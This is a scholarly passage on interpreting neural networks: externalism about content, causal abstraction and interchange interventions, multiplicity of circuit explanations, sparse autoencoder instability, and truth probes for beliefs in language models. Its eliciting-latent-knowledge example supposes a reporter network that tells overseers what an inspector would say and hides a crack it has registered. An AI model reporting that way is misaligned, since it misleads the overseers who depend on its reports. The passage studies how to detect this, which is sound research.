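Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither information nor use is enough by itself. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy. Use works better for these concepts but often leaves several contents possible, as the permutation arguments suggest. Theories increasingly combine the two. For D, the training history is the best reason to exclude doctored pictures, and what the car does next could help distinguish stop signs from red octagons.

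### Identical networks with different contents

If training history helps to determine content, looking inside a finished network may not be enough to tell what its states represent. The view that content depends partly on a system's surroundings or history is called externalism. In the best-known argument for it, Putnam (1975) imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its seas is another substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. A woman on Earth and her exact double on Twin Earth both say "There is water in the sea." Putnam argued that "water" refers to H₂O when the woman on Earth says it and to XYZ when her double does, even though neither can tell the substances apart and nothing relevant inside them differs.

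Othello-GPT allows a precise version of this argument. Suppose its designers had numbered the squares from the opposite corner of the board. Rotating an Othello board 180 degrees changes neither the opening position nor the rules, so the same lists of numbers would still record legal games. Training on them from the same starting weights would produce the same network, but the state that now tracks square E3 would track D6 instead, so someone who had only the weights could not tell which of the two squares the state tracks.

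Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, defend externalism about AI systems. They imagine a program, SmartCredit, that turns about 100,000 numbers concerning a loan applicant, Lucie, into a score of 550. Her bank says this means her credit is poor, and Lucie asks what makes the number mean that. Watching the calculation pass through the network's layers doesn't answer her question. The bank can tell her that engineers trained SmartCredit to match the scores human assessors had given in millions of past cases. With different training data, the same initial program could have learned to judge people's political affiliation or favourite films.

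Cappelen and Dever argue that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of their causal history. They draw on Kripke's causal theory of reference, which requires later speakers to intend to use a name as earlier speakers did. SmartCredit may have no intentions, so Cappelen and Dever argue that philosophers should remove the specifically human elements from such theories before applying them to machines.

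Chalmers describes several ways for an interpreter to accommodate externalism. She can include facts about the environment in her evidence, although she may not know all of them or which ones matter. She can also restrict herself to narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states. Wide content depends on the environment too. The two women in Putnam's story have different wide beliefs about water, but both have beliefs about "the clear liquid around here", which is enough to explain why both turn on a tap when they are thirsty. Or she can combine the two approaches, using facts about the environment where she has them and narrow content elsewhere. Chalmers thinks she would usually lose little explanatory power.

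This works only if the system has states for "clear" and "liquid" and the interpreter knows what they stand for. If their content also depends on the environment, the description is not completely narrow. How much this matters depends on what the interpreter wants to know. She can predict every move Othello-GPT will make, as a number from 1 to 60, without knowing which corner the numbering started from. But Lucie wants to know whether her score is accurate, so she has to know what it measures.

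## Whether a network runs one algorithm rather than another

In the poker example, each of Alice's two possible goals went with a different algorithm, so finding out her goal meant finding out which algorithm she was running. An algorithm in this sense consists of variables, such as "chance of winning", and rules for computing each variable from others. A trained network contains only weights and activations, so the interpreter has to propose an algorithm, match its variables with the activations, and check whether the network runs it. According to an old argument, every network runs every algorithm if the interpreter may match them however she likes.

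### Programs in a rock

Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton, a simple kind of program that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. A traffic light, for example, is a finite automaton that goes from red to green to amber and back to red. The atoms in a rock never stop moving, so the rock is in a slightly different state each second. If we call these states r1, r2, r3 and so on, we can define "red" as r1, r4 or r7, "green" as r2, r5 or r8, and "amber" as r3, r6 or r9. Under these definitions, the rock goes through the traffic light's states in the right order for nine seconds.

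*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects that this only relabels physical states after the fact. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) discusses another reply, that running a program also requires the right counterfactuals. If the traffic light has a button for pedestrians, some state of the rock must count as the button being pressed, and the rock would have to turn "red" if it were in that state. But someone who can define a state by joining any number of physical states with "or" may be able to supply the counterfactuals too. Chalmers proposed a stricter condition in 1996, under which each component of the program's state must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, with matching causal relations between the parts.

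Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop this idea in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, using a theory that researchers also use to test hypotheses about neural networks. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's states under which corresponding interventions have matching effects. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result should give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

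### One swap in an XOR network

XOR is a function of two inputs, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1. Its output is 1 if exactly one input is 1. One algorithm for XOR first computes two variables, OR and AND. OR is 1 if at least one input is 1, and AND is 1 if both are. The algorithm then outputs 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0.

Here is a small network that computes the same function:

h₁ = max(0, a + b), h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂.

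It answers 1 if y is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs (a, b) | h₁ | h₂ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The interpreter hypothesizes that OR is 1 when h₁ is positive and AND is 1 when h₂ is positive. To test the claim about AND, she runs the network on (1, 0) but replaces h₂ with its value on input (1, 1). This swap is called an interchange intervention. The activations are now h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, so y is −1 and the answer changes from 1 to 0. The same swap in the algorithm leaves OR at 1 and sets AND to 1, which also gives 0. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It is 100% for this hypothesis.

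The test can also rule out an algorithm. A rival algorithm could compute XOR from two different variables, "a is 1 and b is 0" and "b is 1 and a is 0", and output 1 if either is true. Suppose she runs the rival on (1, 0) but replaces its first variable with the value from a run on (0, 1). Both variables are then 0, so the rival outputs 0. But the network's hidden activations are identical for these two inputs, so swapping any of them changes nothing and the network still outputs 1. The two algorithms give the same output for every input, yet the intervention shows that this hidden layer computes only one of them.

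Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own unit. One unit might hold the sum of two variables and another their difference. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function, to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two runs, then convert the result back into activations. In distributed alignment search, the most common method, the alignment map is a rotation, trained so that as many swaps as possible have the predicted effect. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses this method and states the usual inference that high accuracy means the network faithfully implements the hypothesis.

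### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests like these single out one explanation, using networks small enough to check almost every possibility. Their main example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly.

They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is deleted, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the readings agreed with one another and with the activations. On average, a circuit had 535.8 such readings, or more than 45,000 across all the circuits.

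They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for places where the network might run it. A network of this depth could implement 56 formulas for XOR, and they tried two. Both passed with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, and the two formulas had a total of 159 minimal mappings onto the network.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different units, so the total of 45,000 is not a count of different algorithms. An interpreter who wants to know a system's goal may not care which units compute it, so the more troubling result for her is that two different algorithms both passed.

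Deleting parts of a network is also a fairly weak test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this with a network that copies its input X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either unit can do the job without the other, so each is a perfect circuit by itself, and preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. Intervening on single units shows that both circuits are incomplete. If X is 1 and an experimenter sets A to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because of B, but a circuit consisting only of A outputs 0. The circuit consisting only of B fails in the same way when the experimenter sets B to 0. Only the circuit with both units matches the network in every case. Some of the 85 XOR circuits might fail a test of this kind.

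Larger networks allowed more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings for known algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The numbers fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, probably because it had less spare capacity, though the decline was statistically significant only up to four gates.

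Language models learn far more than four tasks, which might leave fewer explanations open, but they are also vastly larger. Méloux and colleagues admit that their results may not carry over to such models, though they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone that each did those layers' part of the job.

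Later studies of pre-trained language models have had mixed results. In models with up to 1.4 billion weights, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that changing the example inputs while keeping the task the same led to different but functionally interchangeable circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven of the choices that researchers make when they look for a circuit, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the groups of neurons that a researcher might report as the cause of an answer. It found that alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. At a minimum, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, finding a circuit for a behaviour does not show that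 it is the only one.

### Any algorithm in any network

Méloux and colleagues counted explanations under fairly strict rules for matching units with variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the alignment map can be any reversible function at all. They proved that any algorithm is then a causal abstraction of any network, as long as five assumptions hold:

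1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so each layer preserves all the information about the input.
3. For each layer and each possible output, some activations in that layer would produce that output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task, so it already agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

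The theorem covers interchange interventions, in which every value that an experimenter swaps in comes from another run. Roughly, it works as follows. By the second assumption, the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute from them the value that each of the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, the map has to turn the new values back into activations. It can pick activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts, since by the third assumption such activations exist. The map therefore performs the computation that the interpreter attributes to the network, just as a powerful probe might compute an Othello board from a list of moves.

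These assumptions do not always hold. The small XOR network violates the second because it produces the same activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is why the interpreter could rule out one of the algorithms. But Sutter and colleagues argue that language models come close to satisfying the second assumption. They prove that a transformer, the standard design for language models, almost surely satisfies it before training if one ignores rounding.

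The theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find such maps by training. In one task, a network receives four items and must output whether the answer to "do the first two match?" is the same as the answer to "do the last two match?" Atticus Geiger and colleagues had earlier used rotations as maps on this task and found that the network appeared to run the obvious algorithm, which computes those two answers first. When Sutter and colleagues repeated this, rotations worked well in the early layers but much less well in the third. More flexible maps, themselves small neural networks, worked almost perfectly in every layer. An interpreter's conclusion about where the network stores a variable may therefore depend on the kind of map she uses. With the most flexible map, accuracy exceeded 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

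They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Flexible maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size, and less accurately with two small trained models that never learned the task. These cases go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A random network cannot be running an algorithm for a task it cannot do, so 100% accuracy with such a flexible map is very little evidence that a network runs the algorithm.

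Other results suggest that the test still measures something about the network, because the algorithm became easier to find in the network as it learned the task. The largest model, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training, but maps with one or two layers did so only later. The accuracy of linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, rose roughly in line with the model's own performance.

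In the task with four items, every map tried also failed to fit one algorithm, which copies the first item to a variable and then computes the answer in a single step. Accuracy stayed near 50%, about chance for a yes-or-no question. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to their maps' limited capacity, because the first item seems to be recoverable from the activations. If they are right, a bigger map would succeed, as the theorem predicts. The failure is still useful to an interpreter because it shows that the maps she can train in practice do not fit every algorithm equally well.

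### Limits on the map

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. A test with this restriction can fail. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked in two versions of a language model for the carry in written addition, such as the 1 that moves to the next column in 7 + 5. After training a linear map on 1,024 pairs of problems, the researchers swapped the supposed carry between new problems. The answer changed as predicted in only 1.6% of cases for one version and 12.5% for the other.

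Failing to find a variable with a linear map does not prove that the network lacks it, because the network may store it non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of the activations records which symbol it is and their size records its position. They know of no large pre-trained language model in which researchers have found a causal variable stored non-linearly. But if most searches use linear maps, that is only weak evidence that no such variables exist.

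Linear maps can also succeed when they shouldn't. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can connect causally unrelated features of a network so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. With a somewhat more flexible map, the grammatical gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Even so, the paper recommends trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail.

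*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also requires that the maps be linear and never lengthen the lists of numbers they act on, so that a map cannot amplify a faint trace of a variable into a strong one. None of these restrictions follows from causal abstraction itself. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an abstraction of a network carries over to any reversible re-description of the network. The interpreter therefore needs some other reason to prefer one description, much as Lewis needed naturalness to choose between interpretations that fit equally well.

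Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion that, in their minimal sense of "implement", every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm. But they deny that every such fact explains the network's behaviour. Their example is a circuit for the task with four items, in which one component records whether the first two items match and another computes the final answer directly from all four. No component records whether the last two match, but an experimenter can still define a variable for this, because they match exactly when the first component agrees with the final answer. She can then imitate any intervention on the algorithm that has two intermediate answers, one for each pair. To change the answer for the first pair, however, she has to rewire the component that computes the final answer so that it ignores the first two items. Most people would hesitate to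 say that this circuit works by comparing the two pairs.

Geiger and colleagues think this hesitation arises because people expect a good explanation to predict what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child performs the task with shapes and faces. If she really compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, the original explanation was wrong or too general. They describe a supporting study of language models by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer correctly after an irrelevant change to the task, such as giving prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

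This standard excludes the rock, because the rock's mapping assigns no label to r10 until someone decides what r10 should mean. It also counts against at least some of the flexible maps. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, accuracy was low. But the same kind of map worked on new sentences with familiar names, so it had not merely memorized its examples. How far a map has to generalize before it counts as describing the network is a matter of judgement.

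### Swaps that activate an unused pathway

Even a simple linear swap can have the predicted effect for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. In one version of their example, the network receives a number x and computes

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output is always x, and it comes entirely from h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but never changes.

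Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1, which gives the activations (1, 0, 1), and wants to swap in something from a run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). She chooses the direction along which h₁ and h₂ increase equally. A state's position along this direction depends on h₁ + h₂, which is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second. To make the swap, she adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂ and gets (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if she had swapped h₃. But the swap worked only because it set h₂ to 2, a value that no input gives it. If she instead replaces h₁ and h₂ with their values from the second run, the activations are (5, 0, 1) and the output is still 1. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the first swap that the network stores x along this direction and uses it there.

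Something similar happens in real language models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts that Makelov and colleagues studied the task with two names and found that swapping activations along one direction in a component reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Replacing all of the component's activations increased that preference by 8%. A larger effect from a single direction is a warning but not a decisive test, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues judged to be genuine also had a larger effect than replacing all the activations at the same place. Limiting the size of the change would not catch the illusion either, because a swap along one direction never moves the activations further than a complete replacement would.

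Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that such effects can still be meaningful. According to Méloux and colleagues, part of Wu and colleagues' argument was that an explanation may be useful if it lets people predict and control a network, even if it misdescribes the mechanism. Someone who only wants to change a system's output could accept this. It is less help to an interpreter who wants to know what the system believes, because a swap through a dormant pathway shows what she can make the system do, not how it normally works. *Position* (2026) calls on researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, including the assumption that a swap does not activate dormant circuits.

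### Sparse autoencoders from different seeds

In all these tests, the interpreter proposes the variables herself. A sparse autoencoder is a network that proposes them for her. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and re-expresses each list of activations h as a weighted sum of them:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each d is a feature and each z states how active it is. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but allows only a few features to be active at once, or penalizes the use of many. The hope is that each feature will then correspond to one thing the network represents, such as a city or a grammatical tense.

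If the dictionary reflects the network's own variables, training a second autoencoder from different random starting values should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that it often doesn't. They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Autoencoders that differed only in their starting values shared only 30% of their features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows their method, pairs up the features of two autoencoders and counts a pair as shared only if the two are similar both in what activates them and in what they contribute to the reconstruction. A looser criterion would give a higher figure. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide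 up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

The features that recur across autoencoders seem to be the more important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another autoencoder. Stable features, those likely to have one, carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

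Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features were not just noise. Suppose a network records compass directions as positions on a circle. One autoencoder might learn features for north, east, south and west, and another for north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. The two sets of features differ but describe the same circle. There might be no answer to whether the network "really" uses north or north-east, but the circle would be there in every run.

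Barez and colleagues explain why this instability is hard to avoid. The mathematics guarantees a unique dictionary only if the true features are nearly perpendicular to one another, and a language model's features probably aren't. One recent method retrains the language model together with the autoencoder to make the features perpendicular. This makes the dictionary unique, but it describes the retrained model rather than the original.

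### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have distinguished two algorithms for the same function in one well-studied case, modular addition. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero at a fixed value, as the hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), found that small networks trained on this task can compute it with two different algorithms.

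Both algorithms place each number on a circle. The number a is at the angle wa, at the point (cos wa, sin wa). For a 12-hour clock, w could be 30 degrees. The algorithm they call the clock adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, using rules such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle:

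average = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

This point always lies on the line through the centre at half the angle of the sum, though it may be on either side of the centre. The algorithm therefore has to determine which pair of opposite slices of the pizza contains the point. This takes only absolute values, which standard units compute much more easily than products.

Each algorithm gives every possible answer c a score, and the network outputs the answer with the highest:

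clock score = cos(w(a + b − c)),

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the pizza score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. These three sums all have the answer 2 on a 12-hour clock:

| Sum | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle, which doesn't help to identify the answer. Networks that use the pizza algorithm repeat the calculation with several values of w, so they can use another circle to identify it.

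An interpreter can therefore look for the influence of a − b on the network's scores, even where both algorithms give the same final answer. She can also check the intermediate steps. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues verified the step that doubles the angle by recording one layer's output for every possible input. These predictions are much more specific than the claim that some alignment map exists. But the case is easy, since modular addition has a known mathematical structure and few possible inputs, and the two algorithms differ in their scores as well as their inner workings.

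Later papers question whether there are two algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that both kinds of network end with the same mapping from a pair of angles to the scores. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) holds that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, for example, a number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5 must be 8. Similarly, each group of neurons in the networks narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining the groups leaves only one.

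These accounts need not contradict Zhong and colleagues, because two procedures can differ in their details and still have the same outline. The most detailed description of any network is a complete trace of its calculation for a given input, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the network's straightforward explanation. This trace is always correct but too long and detailed to explain much. The most abstract description is only that the network adds. Whether the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm depends on how much detail the interpreter includes.

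For modular addition, she can choose whichever level of description is convenient. She has less freedom with Alice. Alice's two possible algorithms also share an outline, since both estimate her chance of winning, compare it with one half and then decide whether to call. But a description general enough to cover both would leave out whether Alice calls when the chance is high or low, and therefore whether she wants to win or lose.

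## Belief in language models

Alice's estimate of her chance of winning at poker is one of her credences, so an interpreter who could read that variable in her algorithm would know one of her beliefs. Researchers have looked for similar states inside language models, partly because a model's choices are poor evidence of what it believes. Ramsey measured credences by offering bets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a language model can't collect winnings, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

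Some sceptics say that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a model is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text. Whether any model does so is an empirical question, but to investigate it, researchers need to know what a belief inside a model would look like.

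### Four standards for an internal state

An interpreter may find a pattern of activations that seems to mark statements as true or false, and a probe that reads it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether such a pattern is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A pattern can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. They admit that many theories of belief don't require an internal state of this kind. Representationalism does, and they look for one in language models because behaviour alone offers too little evidence.

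Accuracy requires that the state be mostly right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. A model trained only on the textbooks and newspapers of an invented country might have a state that is consistent, covers every subject and guides its answers, yet marks mostly falsehoods as true. This state would fail only the standard of accuracy. One could object that the model has beliefs and that its trainers have misled it. Lewis's version of charity supports this objection, since it assigns Karl the beliefs we would have formed on his evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein choose accuracy anyway, because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet, and because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well. They accept that reasonableness may be the better test for a model trained on specially selected text.

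A state that marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true fails only the standard of coherence. It could still be accurate on any test that leaves out the word "not". Coherence also requires the state to cover combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French", and to stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. If a model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, the state should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true.

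Suppose a high value of some activation marks truths about cities, but a low value marks truths about numbers. Within each subject, the state could be accurate and coherent, and the model could use it. But it would lack uniformity, because an interpreter would need a different code for each subject and could not read the state on a new one without already knowing some of the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and expect that better methods of reading a model could make it easier to meet.

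Finally, a state might separate truths from falsehoods on every subject even though no later layer uses it. Such a state would fail the standard of use, because deleting it would not change what the model does. To test for use, a researcher could take the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and push it towards "false". If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, it was probably relying on that state. But the right prediction depends on what the model is trying to do, since a liar and an honest speaker would both rely on true beliefs but say different things.

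### True, widely believed, or acceptable to a labeller

Someone who trains a probe for truth needs statements with known answers, but many other properties coincide with truth on such statements. In the table below, the labeller is a careful person who looks things up. The village chapel dates from 1847, but the only guidebook that mentions it has a misprint.

| Statement | True | Widely believed | Acceptable to the labeller |
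|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes |
| Seven is larger than two. | yes | yes | yes |
| Penguins can fly. | no | no | no |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | no | yes | no |
| The village chapel dates from 1874. | no | no | yes |

A probe that got the first three statements right might have found any of the three properties. The statement about the Great Wall separates truth from popular belief, and a researcher can easily add such misconceptions to her data. She can't do the same with the statement about the chapel, which separates truth from what the labeller would accept, because she will label it "true" if she relies on the guidebook. Every label records what some labeller accepted, so the labels alone can't train a probe to track the truth where the labeller is wrong.

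Paul Christiano and colleagues posed this problem in 2021 under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose a model monitors a bridge through hundreds of strain gauges. Engineers train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions about the bridge from the model's activations, using training answers that an inspector supplies by looking at photographs. The reporter could learn either to translate what the model has registered about the bridge or to predict what the inspector would say. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers as long as the inspector is right. If fresh paint hides a crack from the inspector, the first reports the crack and the second answers that the girder is sound.

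If the engineers added the painted girder to the training data, the inspector would label it "sound" and training would penalize the translator. The engineers could instead hide some cracks themselves and label those girders correctly. That would rule out a reporter that predicts the inspector's answer, but not one that predicts the answer of an engineer who knows where the cracks are. An interpreter therefore needs some reason besides fit to the labels to prefer the translator. For example, the translator might be simpler, or it might read a state that the model itself uses.

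### Early truth probes, 2022 to 2024

The experiments that started this line of research used models that newer ones have long since overtaken, but they introduced the methods and objections that later work builds on. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher records the activations for both and adjusts them to remove the general difference between texts that end in "Yes" and texts that end in "No". She then trains a probe that gives each text a probability of being true, by minimizing

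(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + (the smaller of p_yes and p_no)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalizes indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give 0. The idea was that a model's knowledge would satisfy the laws of probability and that few other features of its activations would.

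In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the question fits the formula equally well. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse otherwise. This probe has zero loss on every question, even though it answers "Yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?", because the formula compares only the two answers to the same question. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

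In one experiment, researchers gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, film reviews followed by a verdict of "positive" or "negative". With the ordinary prompt, probes trained without labels classified the reviews well. The researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search predicted the added word perfectly. In another experiment, each prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the probes detected Alice's opinion instead of the review's. The activations still contained information about the review, but Alice's opinion was more prominent.

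The prompt made this outcome more likely by presenting Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copied, so repeating her verdict was a sensible way to continue the text. The result matters to an interpreter because continuing a text sensibly requires a language model to keep track of what the people in it think, and their opinions can be as consistent as the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

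Using labelled data did not solve the problem either. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes on sentences labelled true or false and reported high accuracy. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann noticed that the sentences contained no negations, so they tested the method on sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". They report that accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the training data included some other negated sentences. Probes from contrast-consistent search also failed on negation, so neither kind of probe had found something that met the standard of coherence.

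Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) had more success with linear probes. In their experiments, a single direction in a model's activations separated true statements from false ones across several topics and sentence structures. After asking a model whether a statement was true or false, they could change how it treated the statement by changing the activations along this direction, which was evidence that the model used the direction. But the best direction for sentences such as "Paris is in France" differed from the best one for their negations. One of their hypotheses was that models represent the truth of various kinds of statement without having a single feature for truth.

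Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed that truth occupies two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for a sentence without "not" and −1 for a sentence with it. One direction follows τ. The other follows the product τs, which is +1 whenever the sentence would be true with any "not" removed. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" can't tell the two apart, because there τ and τs are always equal. If τs has a stronger influence on the activations, the probe might learn a score such as τ + 3τs:

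| Sentence | τ | τs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Paris is in Australia. | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | +1 | +2 |

This probe classifies the first two sentences correctly and misclassifies both negations. An interpreter who trained a probe on both kinds of sentence could find the direction that varies with τ alone.

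### Which direction is truth?

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) suggest that the two directions are a stage in the model's processing. They probed every layer of four models, whereas Bürger and colleagues had examined one layer. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. This score, called AUROC, is 1 for a perfect probe, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one.

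In a Llama model with 32 layers, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onward. Yet between layers 4 and 10 it scored about 0 on the negated sentences, just like the probe in the table. In layer 7, the direction for τs accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the direction for τ for about 10%. The two were about equal in layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied. In the middle layers, the direction for τ accounted for more than the direction for τs, and the probe worked on negated sentences too. The model seems to link Paris with France first and take account of "not" only in later layers. An interpreter who probed only layer 7 might wrongly conclude that the model's beliefs were incoherent, because the model had not yet processed the negation.

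Probes were less successful when the model had to count or calculate. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on them. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, and the models had at most about 9 billion weights, so a model may have had no correct belief about the hardest sums for a probe to find.

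Putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the truth direction for simple facts, making it almost perpendicular to the one the researchers had found without the question. The model may still have held the same beliefs but stored them differently when the prompt included a question. With the question added, probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to simple facts.

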